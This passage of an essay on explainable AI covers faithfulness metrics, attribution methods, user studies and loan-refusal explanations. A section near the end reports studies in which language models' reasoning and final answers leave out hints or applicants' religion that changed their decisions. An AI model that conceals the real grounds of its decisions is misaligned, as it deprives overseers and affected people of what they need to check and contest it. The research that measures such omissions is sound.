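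If a purpose-free standard exists, different tests of an explanation should mostly give consistent results, attribution methods should give more similar answers as researchers improve them, and an explanation that scores well for one use should do well for others. If the standard depends on the purpose, competent researchers will keep disagreeing, and the best method will change with the use. Disagreement alone would not prove that purposes matter, because researchers could be measuring different properties that don't depend on purpose, just as one surveyor might measure a house's height and another its floor area.

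### A score called faithfulness

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, wanted to help engineers choose among a growing number of attribution methods. One of their tests, faithfulness correlation, picks sets of features, replaces each set with baseline values, and checks whether the output changes most for the sets with the largest attributions:

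faithfulness = corr [ Σ φᵢ over the features i in S , f(x) − f(x with the features in S replaced) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, f is the model, x is the person's data, and S ranges over sets of features of one chosen size. The correlation is 1 if the two quantities rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The refused applicant's attributions were −40 for income, −20 for credit history and −15 for her missed payment. Replacing her income with the average raises her score from 540 to 580, so the difference in the formula is −40, the same as the attribution. The other two attributions also match their differences, so the explanation gets a perfect score of 1.

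Some much worse explanations also score a perfect 1. If the bank doubled all three numbers, they would add up to −150 instead of −75, but the correlation would not change. Hancox-Li and Kumar write that a perfect score implies that the attributions add up to the whole, which overlooks that correlation does not depend on scale. The bank could also add 30 to each number, giving −10, +10 and +15. Every set has the same size, so every sum would rise by the same amount and the correlation would still be 1. The bank could then truthfully report a perfect faithfulness score for an explanation that counts her missed payment in her favour.

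The test can also be too strict, because it assumes that the effects of features are additive. For the model that gives 10 points only to people with both a steady job and a clean record, no pair of shares can score above about 0.82, even if the test uses sets of every size, including the empty set.

### Tests that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues put this test and seven others into a common form. They describe each test by the changes it makes to the input, the model responses that count in the explanation's favour, and the way it combines the results. Two of the eight, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that only name some features. Sufficiency tests whether the model still supports the decision when only the named features are kept, and comprehensiveness tests whether that support falls when they are removed.

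Suppose, with invented figures, that a model adds 6 risk points for anyone with a bankruptcy, an unpaid court debt or both, and 3 for a short credit history. A woman with all three has 9 points, and the bank refuses her. It could name either of two reasons:

| Reason named | Risk points if only this feature stays | Risk points if only this feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 6 | 9 |
| Short credit history | 3 | 6 |

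Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure the model correctly, but they favour different explanations. The bankruptcy scores higher on sufficiency because it produces most of the risk by itself. But removing it changes nothing while the court debt remains, whereas removing the short credit history would leave her with 3 fewer points, so the credit history scores higher on comprehensiveness.

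Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might be measuring the same thing with different errors, or they might share a general idea of faithfulness but fill in the details differently. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third. All eight tests compare an explanation with the model's own outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but a list of features leaves open what is being claimed about them. "Bankruptcy" could mean that the bankruptcy was enough to produce a high risk, or that she would have done better without it. This argument supports separate standards more than it may seem to, because the test has a right answer once somebody specifies what the explanation claims.

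Such conflicts are common in practice. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed judging each test by its "diagnosticity", the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations. To measure this, researchers need pairs in which they already know which explanation is more faithful, for instance a real explanation and a random one. A test that can distinguish those two may still not help them choose between the bankruptcy and the short credit history.

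The tests still did not agree closely in 2026. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, one faithfulness test had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, but two tests were uncorrelated with the rest. One of the two was infidelity, which checks whether attributions predict how much the model's output changes when the input is altered. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduced a test that builds a small predictor from each explanation and checks how well it matches the model on new cases. Its rankings of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with those from a test called faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with those from infidelity.

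Explanations that language models write for their own answers have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to such explanations from four models. On one set of questions, the tests gave opposite results 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

### Methods that disagree

Attribution methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks, the median correlations between the methods' feature rankings were below 0.5, although people often treat the methods as interchangeable. It argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different quantities. Two methods should be called inconsistent only if both explain the same output, use the same baseline, fill in missing features in the same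 way, and estimate their results accurately.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces the differences between explanations mainly to how methods fill in missing features and how they count interactions. It also searches the data for regions where explanations agree. Neither cause applies to a model that only adds up unrelated features, so methods with the same baseline should converge, as a purpose-free standard predicts. But people hardly need help understanding a model that simple. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can agree and all be wrong. It also notes that a single method can give conflicting answers under different settings.

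Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have very different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same kind, but often disagreed between different kinds, such as decision trees and linear formulas. This is compatible with a purpose-free standard, since two models can reach the same output in different ways and each attribution may describe its own model correctly. But a bank's choice between two such models matters for accountability, because both could refuse the same people while their attributions give different reasons for the refusals.

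*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are closely correlated. Suppose a bank retrains its model every month, and equally accurate versions rely more on income in some months and on savings in others. A ranking that is faithful to each version will keep changing, so a stable ranking must be wrong about some versions. The bank can avoid both problems only by not ranking income against savings, which makes the ranking incomplete.

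The proof does not establish which property to give up. An engineer debugging this month's version needs a faithful ranking, even if it is unstable. An ombudsman comparing refusals from different months might prefer a tie between income and savings to reasons that depend on when someone applied.

### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Whether raising one feature would raise the score matters to most refused applicants. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved an earlier result about how well anyone could answer this question from the attributions alone.

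Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution must be the same as if its function were the whole model. Both SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have these properties.

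The theorem also assumes that the feature's value can move a little in either direction and that the baseline includes some values outside that small range. The model must come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now take any rule for deciding from the attributions whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. Call its guaranteed success rate on models where the score falls its sensitivity, and its guaranteed success rate on models where the score rises its specificity. The theorem states that

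specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

For example, two banks might use models that depend only on income, with the same baseline, in which half the applicants earn £20,000 and half earn £50,000.

| Income | Score at Bank A | Score at Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 500 | 500 |
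| £25,000 | 520 | 560 |
| £30,000 | 540 | 540 |
| £35,000 | 560 | 520 |
| £50,000 | 620 | 620 |

The average baseline score is 560 at both banks. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 540 at both, so both tell her that her income contributed −20 points. If she raises her income to £35,000, she gains 20 points at Bank A and loses 20 at Bank B. Bank B's model is odd, but a flexible model could learn such a dip from a few borrowers at that income who happened to default.

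The theorem concerns guarantees, so real models could still usually be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They found the true answers by changing one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the person's feature values sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

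The reliable solution is to ask the model directly. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and someone wants to know whether moving the feature within a range δ can change the output by ε. With n random trials, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

If L is 1, the range is 5% and the change is 1%, five trials detect the change 92% of the time. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 trials, which a bank with its own model can still run easily.

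Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the task precisely before they choose a method. Their results are strong evidence that a good score for one use does not guarantee a good score for another, since attributions can correctly divide a difference into shares and still be useless as advice. But their own check on the attributions did not depend on anyone's social purpose, so the bank and the applicant would see the same score at £35,000.

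### Several criteria instead of one

If one score cannot cover every use, researchers can list several criteria. Bhatt and colleagues had three in 2020, since they also wanted explanations to be simple and to change little when the input barely changes. More recent lists include the audience and the goal. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a member of a target group understand something, in a particular context and for a particular goal. Under this definition, nobody can tell whether something is an explanation without naming an audience, although correctness is a separate requirement that does not vary with the audience.

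In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match explanation methods to four groups. For developers, they recommend circuit tracing, which looks for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. They recommend counterfactuals for people who use a model's output, those who audit it and those it affects. These pairings are sensible, but the paper illustrates them with an imagined case and does not test whether each group does better with its recommended method.

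Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, go further and describe a separate kind of system called Explanatory AI. Ordinary explainable AI addresses how the model arrived at an output, while Explanatory AI addresses why the output makes sense to the person who has to act on it. The two also differ in how they communicate, what counts as a good explanation, how much they adapt to the user, and how they manage the amount of information. For example, a bank might give an auditor a report on feature importance and use a language model to write the applicant an explanation of the same decision. Meske and colleagues developed the idea partly from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts.

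"Why does this make sense?" is a reasonable question for a nurse deciding whether to follow a recommendation, but it is dangerous to answer for a refused applicant because it presupposes that the decision makes sense. If the bank has somebody else's missed payment on her file, a fluent account of why lenders worry about missed payments would make the mistake harder to notice. Meske and colleagues give priority to whether an explanation is plausible in context, but they partly guard against this problem by requiring explanations to remain truthful and faithful to the model. That requirement works only if somebody checks whether explanations meet it, separately from testing how well people understand them.

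Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) propose such paired tests in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They say that an explanation has to fit both the system's causal story, which they call "model-fit", and the setting in which people must judge, justify and act, which they call "world-fit". World-fit is a looser sense of accountability than Bovens's, since nobody need face any consequences. In the loan case, a test of model-fit would check whether the missed payment lowered the score. A test of world-fit would check whether the applicant could see why a missed payment might matter to a lender, and could object if it shouldn't.

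Their own study tested only part of this. They used a language model to explain why a classifier had judged online reviews to be fake, and 166 people preferred these explanations to highlighted words on all six scales. The study did not check whether the explanations were faithful to the classifier. The scales also overlapped heavily, with a correlation of about 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability. Participants may therefore have given one overall impression several times, in which case the extra criteria added little information.

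### Testing explanations where people use them

Hancox-Li and Kumar want researchers to start from the setting in which an explanation will be used. They recommend testing explanations on the people who will use them, with real problems and data. They want researchers to pay particular attention to groups that algorithms have harmed and to involve them in designing explanations. They also recommend avoiding benchmarks or using them with extreme caution, because a fixed benchmark steers researchers towards some goals and audiences over others.

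Hancox-Li and Kumar concede that tests without a context make methods easier to compare. If a hospital tests one method on twelve nurses and a bank tests another on 200 refused applicants, the results don't show which method is better, or even whether the field is improving. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest a compromise. They used the same eight datasets for every method, as a benchmark does, but tied the results to two stated questions and did not claim to measure explanations in general. This avoids most of what Hancox-Li and Kumar object to, provided that applicants actually have those questions.

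A more serious problem is that whoever pays for the test may choose the purpose. A bank could decide that its letters are meant to help customers accept its decisions, and judge the letters by how few complaints they draw. The most soothing letter would then score best, even if it hid errors. Shanklin and colleagues mention a related concern, that the ambiguity of explanations lets companies pick ones that are hard to contest. A fixed public benchmark offers some protection, because the bank cannot change it. Regulators could offer more by setting the purpose themselves. Shanklin and colleagues suggest publishing each test's choices and the reasons for them, which would at least let an applicant's lawyer see that the bank had treated a lack of complaints as success.

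Participation can also be token, and Hancox-Li and Kumar say that it is not a cure-all. For example, a bank could invite refused applicants to comment on the wording of its letters after its engineers had chosen the baseline, the number of reasons and the way to group features. Those choices determine which reasons appear, so the applicants would need some power over them to make much difference. Applicants might also disagree with each other, because someone who suspects an error in her file needs different information from someone who suspects discrimination.

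Researchers can test explanations in context without letting the people affected decide anything. Meske and colleagues observed nursing staff at work but wrote the design principles themselves. Naveed and colleagues recruited their 166 participants online, a practice that Hancox-Li and Kumar criticise. It is less of a problem here because ordinary internet users are the people who read online reviews.

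Hancox-Li and Kumar also propose making charts look less authoritative. Designers could show the attributions of closely correlated features as uncertain, discourage people from reading log-odds as probabilities, or display several accounts of the same model side by side. Showing several accounts seems best when methods disagree because they answer different questions. For the applicant with both flags, one method gave her group exactly 0 points and the other gave it exactly 2. A blurred bar between them would wrongly suggest that the answer was unknown, while two labelled numbers would show her that she could choose which question to ask.

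Deliberately ambiguous explanations suit data scientists, who may trust their charts too much, better than they suit the people a model makes decisions about. An applicant needs a definite reason so that she can contest it if it is false. A letter saying that several factors may have played a part and that other interpretations were possible would give her nothing to dispute.

### Different questions or different purposes

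An explanation that served every purpose would have to leave nothing out. Mattioli and colleagues observe that the complete model and its training data might count as a complete explanation, but that no human could understand it. Anyone who writes a shorter one has to choose what to include, so a defender of a purpose-free standard needs a rule for choosing that does not mention social aims.

The best candidate for a purpose-free standard is probably that an explanation should include whatever most helps people predict the model's outputs. The test that builds a predictor from each explanation applies roughly this rule, and almost everyone has some use for predictions. But somebody still has to decide which cases people should be able to predict. An explanation can also support good predictions while being wrong about what the model uses, as Zerilli's defence of brief explanations showed.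 The rule therefore gives a purpose-free standard for one kind of understanding, but it doesn't show that this is the kind people lack.

The notices that American lenders send are a harder test, because the law already specifies that they must give the principal reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for identifying those reasons. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

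In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons cites the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

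The lender could instead rank each factor by how much the risk would fall without it. That would fix this notice but fail for the woman with a bankruptcy and a court debt. Removing either one alone would not lower her risk, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the wording of the rules does not settle how to treat such combinations, though they think the form of the notice and the regulations support some choices, such as comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. How to treat combinations depends partly on the purpose of notices, which includes helping people find errors and improve their applications.

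This is the best technical evidence that a standard can depend on a social purpose. Two notices can both be true of the model, but one can still answer the legal question better because it gives the applicant a fairer chance to correct the record. A defender of separate standards can reply that the purpose only determines what "principal reason" means, and that once a regulator has chosen a meaning, the bank and the applicant will calculate the same reasons. This reply is correct, and it also applies to every other dispute about tests and methods described above. None of those studies found two tests of the same claim about the same model, using the same comparisons, that gave different verdicts because different people were affected.

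The evidence therefore shows that the standards for a good explanation depend on the question it answers, and that social purposes matter when they help to choose that question. Often they play no part in the choice, as when an engineer is debugging a model. An auditor can also find that a notice is false without knowing why the bank sent it, but she has to know what Congress wanted notices to do before she can find that a true notice gives the wrong two reasons.

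## Whether an explanation can meet one goal and fail the other

A bank can send an applicant a letter with the right two reasons for refusing her and still leave her with nobody to complain to. It might also convince her that its decision was fair without telling her anything true about it. Both cases bear on whether knowledge and accountability goals are separate in practice. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which people read explanations and then answer questions or make decisions, and from tests of what language models write about their own answers.

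### Explanations that please people without teaching them

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it looks like an explanation but contains no new information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted empty excuses for small inconveniences.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested empty explanations on 189 people in the United States. Participants chose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension, which pays more per month to those who claim later. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third of them also read a real explanation, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most in the long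 run. The rest read no explanation. All three groups then took a test on ten new cases.

In the test, people who had read real explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the software. Two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about whether people had enjoyed using it, which makes this result less surprising. People who read empty explanations were also no more satisfied with the practice session than those who read none. The study gives good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, but it does not show that people are happy with any explanation they get.

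*Beyond Satisfaction* tested how well people learned about pensions. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) asked 213 people how much they trusted a system for Bayesian optimisation, a method of choosing which settings to try next. The explanations used pictures, rules or ordinary language. People trusted the system more when it came with an explanation, whatever the format, but they did not rate their ability to understand and predict it any higher.

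Explanations don't always increase trust, and in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) they never did. For a classifier that was right 76% of the time, explanations that matched the model poorly reduced people's trust, while more faithful ones made no significant difference. Whatever explanation they saw, people distrusted a classifier that was right only 3% of the time. They can evidently recognise a bad system when its mistakes are obvious. A refused applicant is less able to do so, because she sees only one decision and usually can't tell whether it was a mistake.

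In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of the participants to solve, and half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw the answers either alone or with one addition, such as the model's "reasoning trace", the text it generates before it answers. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from other rates reported in the paper.

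| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support only part of this. An argument in favour of an answer made people 14 points more likely to accept it when it was right and 5 points more likely when it was wrong, so the argument seems to have informed them a little as well. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 5-point rise could easily be due to chance. The 6-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers among people who saw both sides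 could be too, although it is worth following up. A bank's refusal letter is usually a one-sided argument for the bank's decision. If it also had to give the best case against the refusal, the applicant could use that case in a complaint.

Experts can be too trusting as well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in census income data and watched eleven data scientists examine a model trained on it. Some used SHAP charts, and others used a readable type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. In one planted problem, a tenth of the people with high incomes had their ages changed to 38, so the charts showed a spike in income at that age. Only four of the eleven were suspicious. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows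 it... makes sense." On average, the eleven noticed two or three of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who worked with machine learning. No more than 5.6% accurately described what the scores on any one type of chart represented, and about half did not understand the scores at all. Some participants saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important features appear the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, which shows that they paid some attention to the content. But they were no less willing to deploy it, and about two thirds of all participants rated it ready. Participants who had more experience or read the charts more accurately were more cautious. The charts for the readable model were easier to read than the SHAP charts.

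To account for its use of a model, a bank may want to show an ombudsman that its staff checked the model first. If the employee who signed the form could not say what the chart measured, her signature is poor evidence that she checked the model, even if she was sincere.

### Fairer decisions and the feeling of fairness

None of these experiments shows that an explanation can meet a social goal without providing knowledge. Satisfying someone with an empty explanation does not make anyone accountable to her. A better test is whether explanations make decisions fairer or help people recognise unfair ones.

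*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a case. The study asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half White, to grant or deny parole in cases adapted from real criminal records. The records were balanced so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history. Participants decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation from an AI, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was. There was no AI. The researchers made half the recommendations correct and produced the charts with a random number generator.

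The charts therefore contained no true information about any model. Yet the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for White candidates was smallest when the charts were present, and Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions fairer. If so, the charts would have met a social goal without meeting the epistemic one. But participants made more decisions in some conditions than in others, and a gap between two percentages tends to be larger when each is based on only a few decisions. The last column shows the average gap that unbiased people would show if they got 60% of decisions right, which is about the participants' own accuracy.

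| Condition | Decisions | Average gap by race | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. But the gaps they observed are no larger than chance would produce, so the study provides little evidence that the charts reduced bias, or that there was much bias in the first place.

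In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) ran a much larger experiment with explanations that were true. They showed 600 people 14 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a teacher. Software recommended an answer for each biography and was right about eight. Its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. It classified three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

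One group saw no explanation. A second saw highlights from a model that used job-related words, such as "research", and a third saw highlights from a model that used gender-related words, such as "husband". The two models made identical recommendations, and both were simple enough for the highlights to show accurately which words they used.

People who saw gendered words highlighted overruled the software more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. The difference was 4.5 percentage points, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a news item from the University of Texas. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. Accuracy was 59% without highlights, 57% with job-related highlights and 58% with gendered ones. Someone who always followed the software would have scored 57%.

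The highlights did affect fairness. People who saw the gendered words classified more women as professors, including women who were not, and this narrowed the difference between the error rates for men and women. The job-related words gave a true and reassuring explanation, but they widened this difference because people became more willing to accept recommendations that fitted the stereotypes.

The explanation gave people accurate knowledge of how the model worked and a legitimate reason to object, since the model used the word "husband" to guess someone's job. But it did not show them which recommendations were wrong. If complaints were the only form of accountability, the maker of the gendered model would probably face more of them than the maker of the other model, although both models made the same mistakes about the same people.

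People's sense of fairness responds to information. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which people considered an algorithm less fair when an explanation helped them see that it distributed things unequally, and fairer when the explanation revealed an equal distribution. Well-informed people should react this way. But much depends on what the explanation reveals. In the experiment with biographies, participants learned which words the models used but not how many mistakes the models made about women.

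### True information that an applicant cannot use

Conversely, an explanation can give people accurate information without helping them hold anyone accountable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability". In one of its examples, a bank sends a SHAP chart to a rejected applicant with no technical training. In another, the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned more than $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she were a man.

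Everything in the second letter is true. The applicant learns something about the model that she could use to plan her next application, but the bank has left out the one fact that would give her a case against it. A rule requiring accurate explanations would not prevent this omission.

Meske and colleagues give a medical example in which software recommends changing a patient's dose and shows scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. An engineer could use these scores to check the model. A nurse needs to know whether the change makes clinical sense, which she can't judge from the scores. They may even make her position worse, because if the new dose harmed the patient, the hospital could point out that she had an explanation and went ahead.

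Even usable information may not help someone who lacks the power to get a decision changed. Suppose Stewart's loan applicant could check the bank's data after all, and proved that the bank had counted another person's missed payment against her. If the bank ignored her letter and no regulator or court would take up the matter, she would know what had gone wrong but still not have the loan.

The same can happen to someone inside the bank. An analyst might discover that the model penalises one postcode for no good reason, report it to the head of lending, and see the bank use the model anyway. She may understand the model better than any customer or regulator, but that does not make anyone answer for it. Some respondents to Kaur and colleagues' survey noticed problems and argued against using the model, but the survey could not show whether an employer would have listened to them.

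Knowledge can sometimes help people gain power they lack, as it did in the outcry over Britain's calculated exam grades. But the pupils all had the same complaint at the same time, and the country was paying attention. Applicants whom a bank refuses one by one may never learn that others share their complaint.

These cases don't show how often accurate knowledge fails to produce accountability. There is much less systematic evidence on this than on trust, probably because it is harder to collect. Researchers can survey hundreds of people online in an afternoon about whether a decision seems fair. To find out whether explanations help people win complaints, they would have to follow real applicants for months, with the banks' cooperation.

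### What language models leave out

Language models can fail in both ways at once, by giving true and convincing reasons for their own decisions that omit something important.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often this happens in 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before they answer. Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young took this as a sign that the hint had influenced it, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

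The models switched 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints about the model's own earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same responses differently gave an overall rate of 82.6%. An earlier study, which Young partly repeated, found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the higher rate partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. No single figure therefore describes how honest language models are about their reasons, and results for these models, all available by early 2026, are a poor guide to newer ones.

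Most people who receive a decision would see only the model's final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, which left little reason to discuss anything else. In either case, someone who read only the answer would usually not learn what had changed it.

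In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions more like a bank's by having seven language models assess loan, job and university applications. An automated procedure changed one detail at a time to find details that affected the decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason. For loans, they compared versions of 2,500 applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 92 approvals. When changing the religion reversed a decision, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses.

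In one pair of applications with the same finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in the first version and as outweighed by good credit in the second. In hiring, several models also favoured women, or applicants with names more common among Black Americans, by about three to five points, and their explanations usually left this out. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of this kind, whether or not it is unfair. Their procedure searches only for influences missing from a model's explanation, so it can't show how often an explanation is complete.

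An account that leaves out religion partly meets the epistemic goal. The applicant learns that her debts counted against her, which is probably true, but she would wrongly expect the model to refuse anyone with the same finances. The omission is more serious for accountability, because she has no reason to suspect that religion played a part and so is unlikely to raise it. If she asks the model for more detail, the answer may have the same gap, and the bank may pass it on in good faith. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people can also design explanations to mislead those who rely on them, so a plausible account is weak evidence of a model's real grounds if nobody has tested it.

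Even if no letter had ever mentioned religion, a regulator could run the same comparison on the bank's model and demand an explanation for the 3.7 points. An incomplete account defeats accountability only when people have no other information about the model. But the regulator would be replacing the model's account with more accurate knowledge of what the model does.

### An experiment on accountability without knowledge

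None of these cases shows accountability without accurate knowledge, but none rules it out either.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as accountability. Suppose 1,000 applicants appeal a bank's refusals, 200 of which were mistakes, and a reviewer who knows nothing about the cases overturns 30% at random. She will correct about 60 mistakes and reverse about 240 sound decisions. The bank has answered to someone and faced consequences, which is arguably enough for Bovens's definition. But a careful bank and a careless one would each lose 30% of their appeals. If accountability is meant to improve banks' behavior, the consequences have to depend on what the bank did.

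An experiment could test for this directly. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) examines the separate effects of explanations, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision on how fair people think the decision is. A study of accountability could separate information from power in a similar way, but measure how many mistakes people corrected instead of how fair they thought the decisions were.

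The researchers would start with records of people who had all received loans, so that they knew who had repaid. They would build a lending model and give it known faults, such as a penalty for one postcode and some missed payments recorded against the wrong people. Some participants would play applicants whom the model had refused, and others would play reviewers. In half the groups, the reviewer could reverse a refusal and fine the bank. In the other half, she could only pass on a comment. Within each half, the groups would receive different information:

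- nothing about the model;
- a fluent but false account of the decision;
- an accurate account of what the model used;
- repayment and refusal rates for different districts, with no account of the model.

The main measure would be whether reviewers overturned mistaken refusals more often than sound ones. If they did so with no information, or with a false account, that would be evidence that accountability can work without accurate knowledge of the model. If they did so only with an accurate account or with the district figures, that would support the view that accountability depends on knowledge. Comparing the last two groups would show what kind of knowledge it needs, because the district figures should help reviewers find the postcode penalty but not the missed payments recorded against the wrong people. The researchers would need about 390 appeals in each of the eight groups, or roughly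 3,100 in all, to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one.

The researchers would also have to control what the applicants know about themselves. An applicant who has never missed a payment can say so, and a reviewer who believed her might correct the mistake without learning anything from the bank about the model. The researchers could give only some applicants true facts about their histories and see whether the others won their appeals for the right reasons.

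Accountability is most likely to work without an informed reviewer if the bank looks for the model's faults itself. If the experiment ran for several rounds, participants who played the bank might start looking once they knew that a reviewer could fine them, even if the reviewer was guessing. But random fines would give them little reason to look, because fixing the faults would not reduce the fines. If they still found and corrected faults, the reviewer would have succeeded without accurate knowledge, but only because the bank had acquired it.
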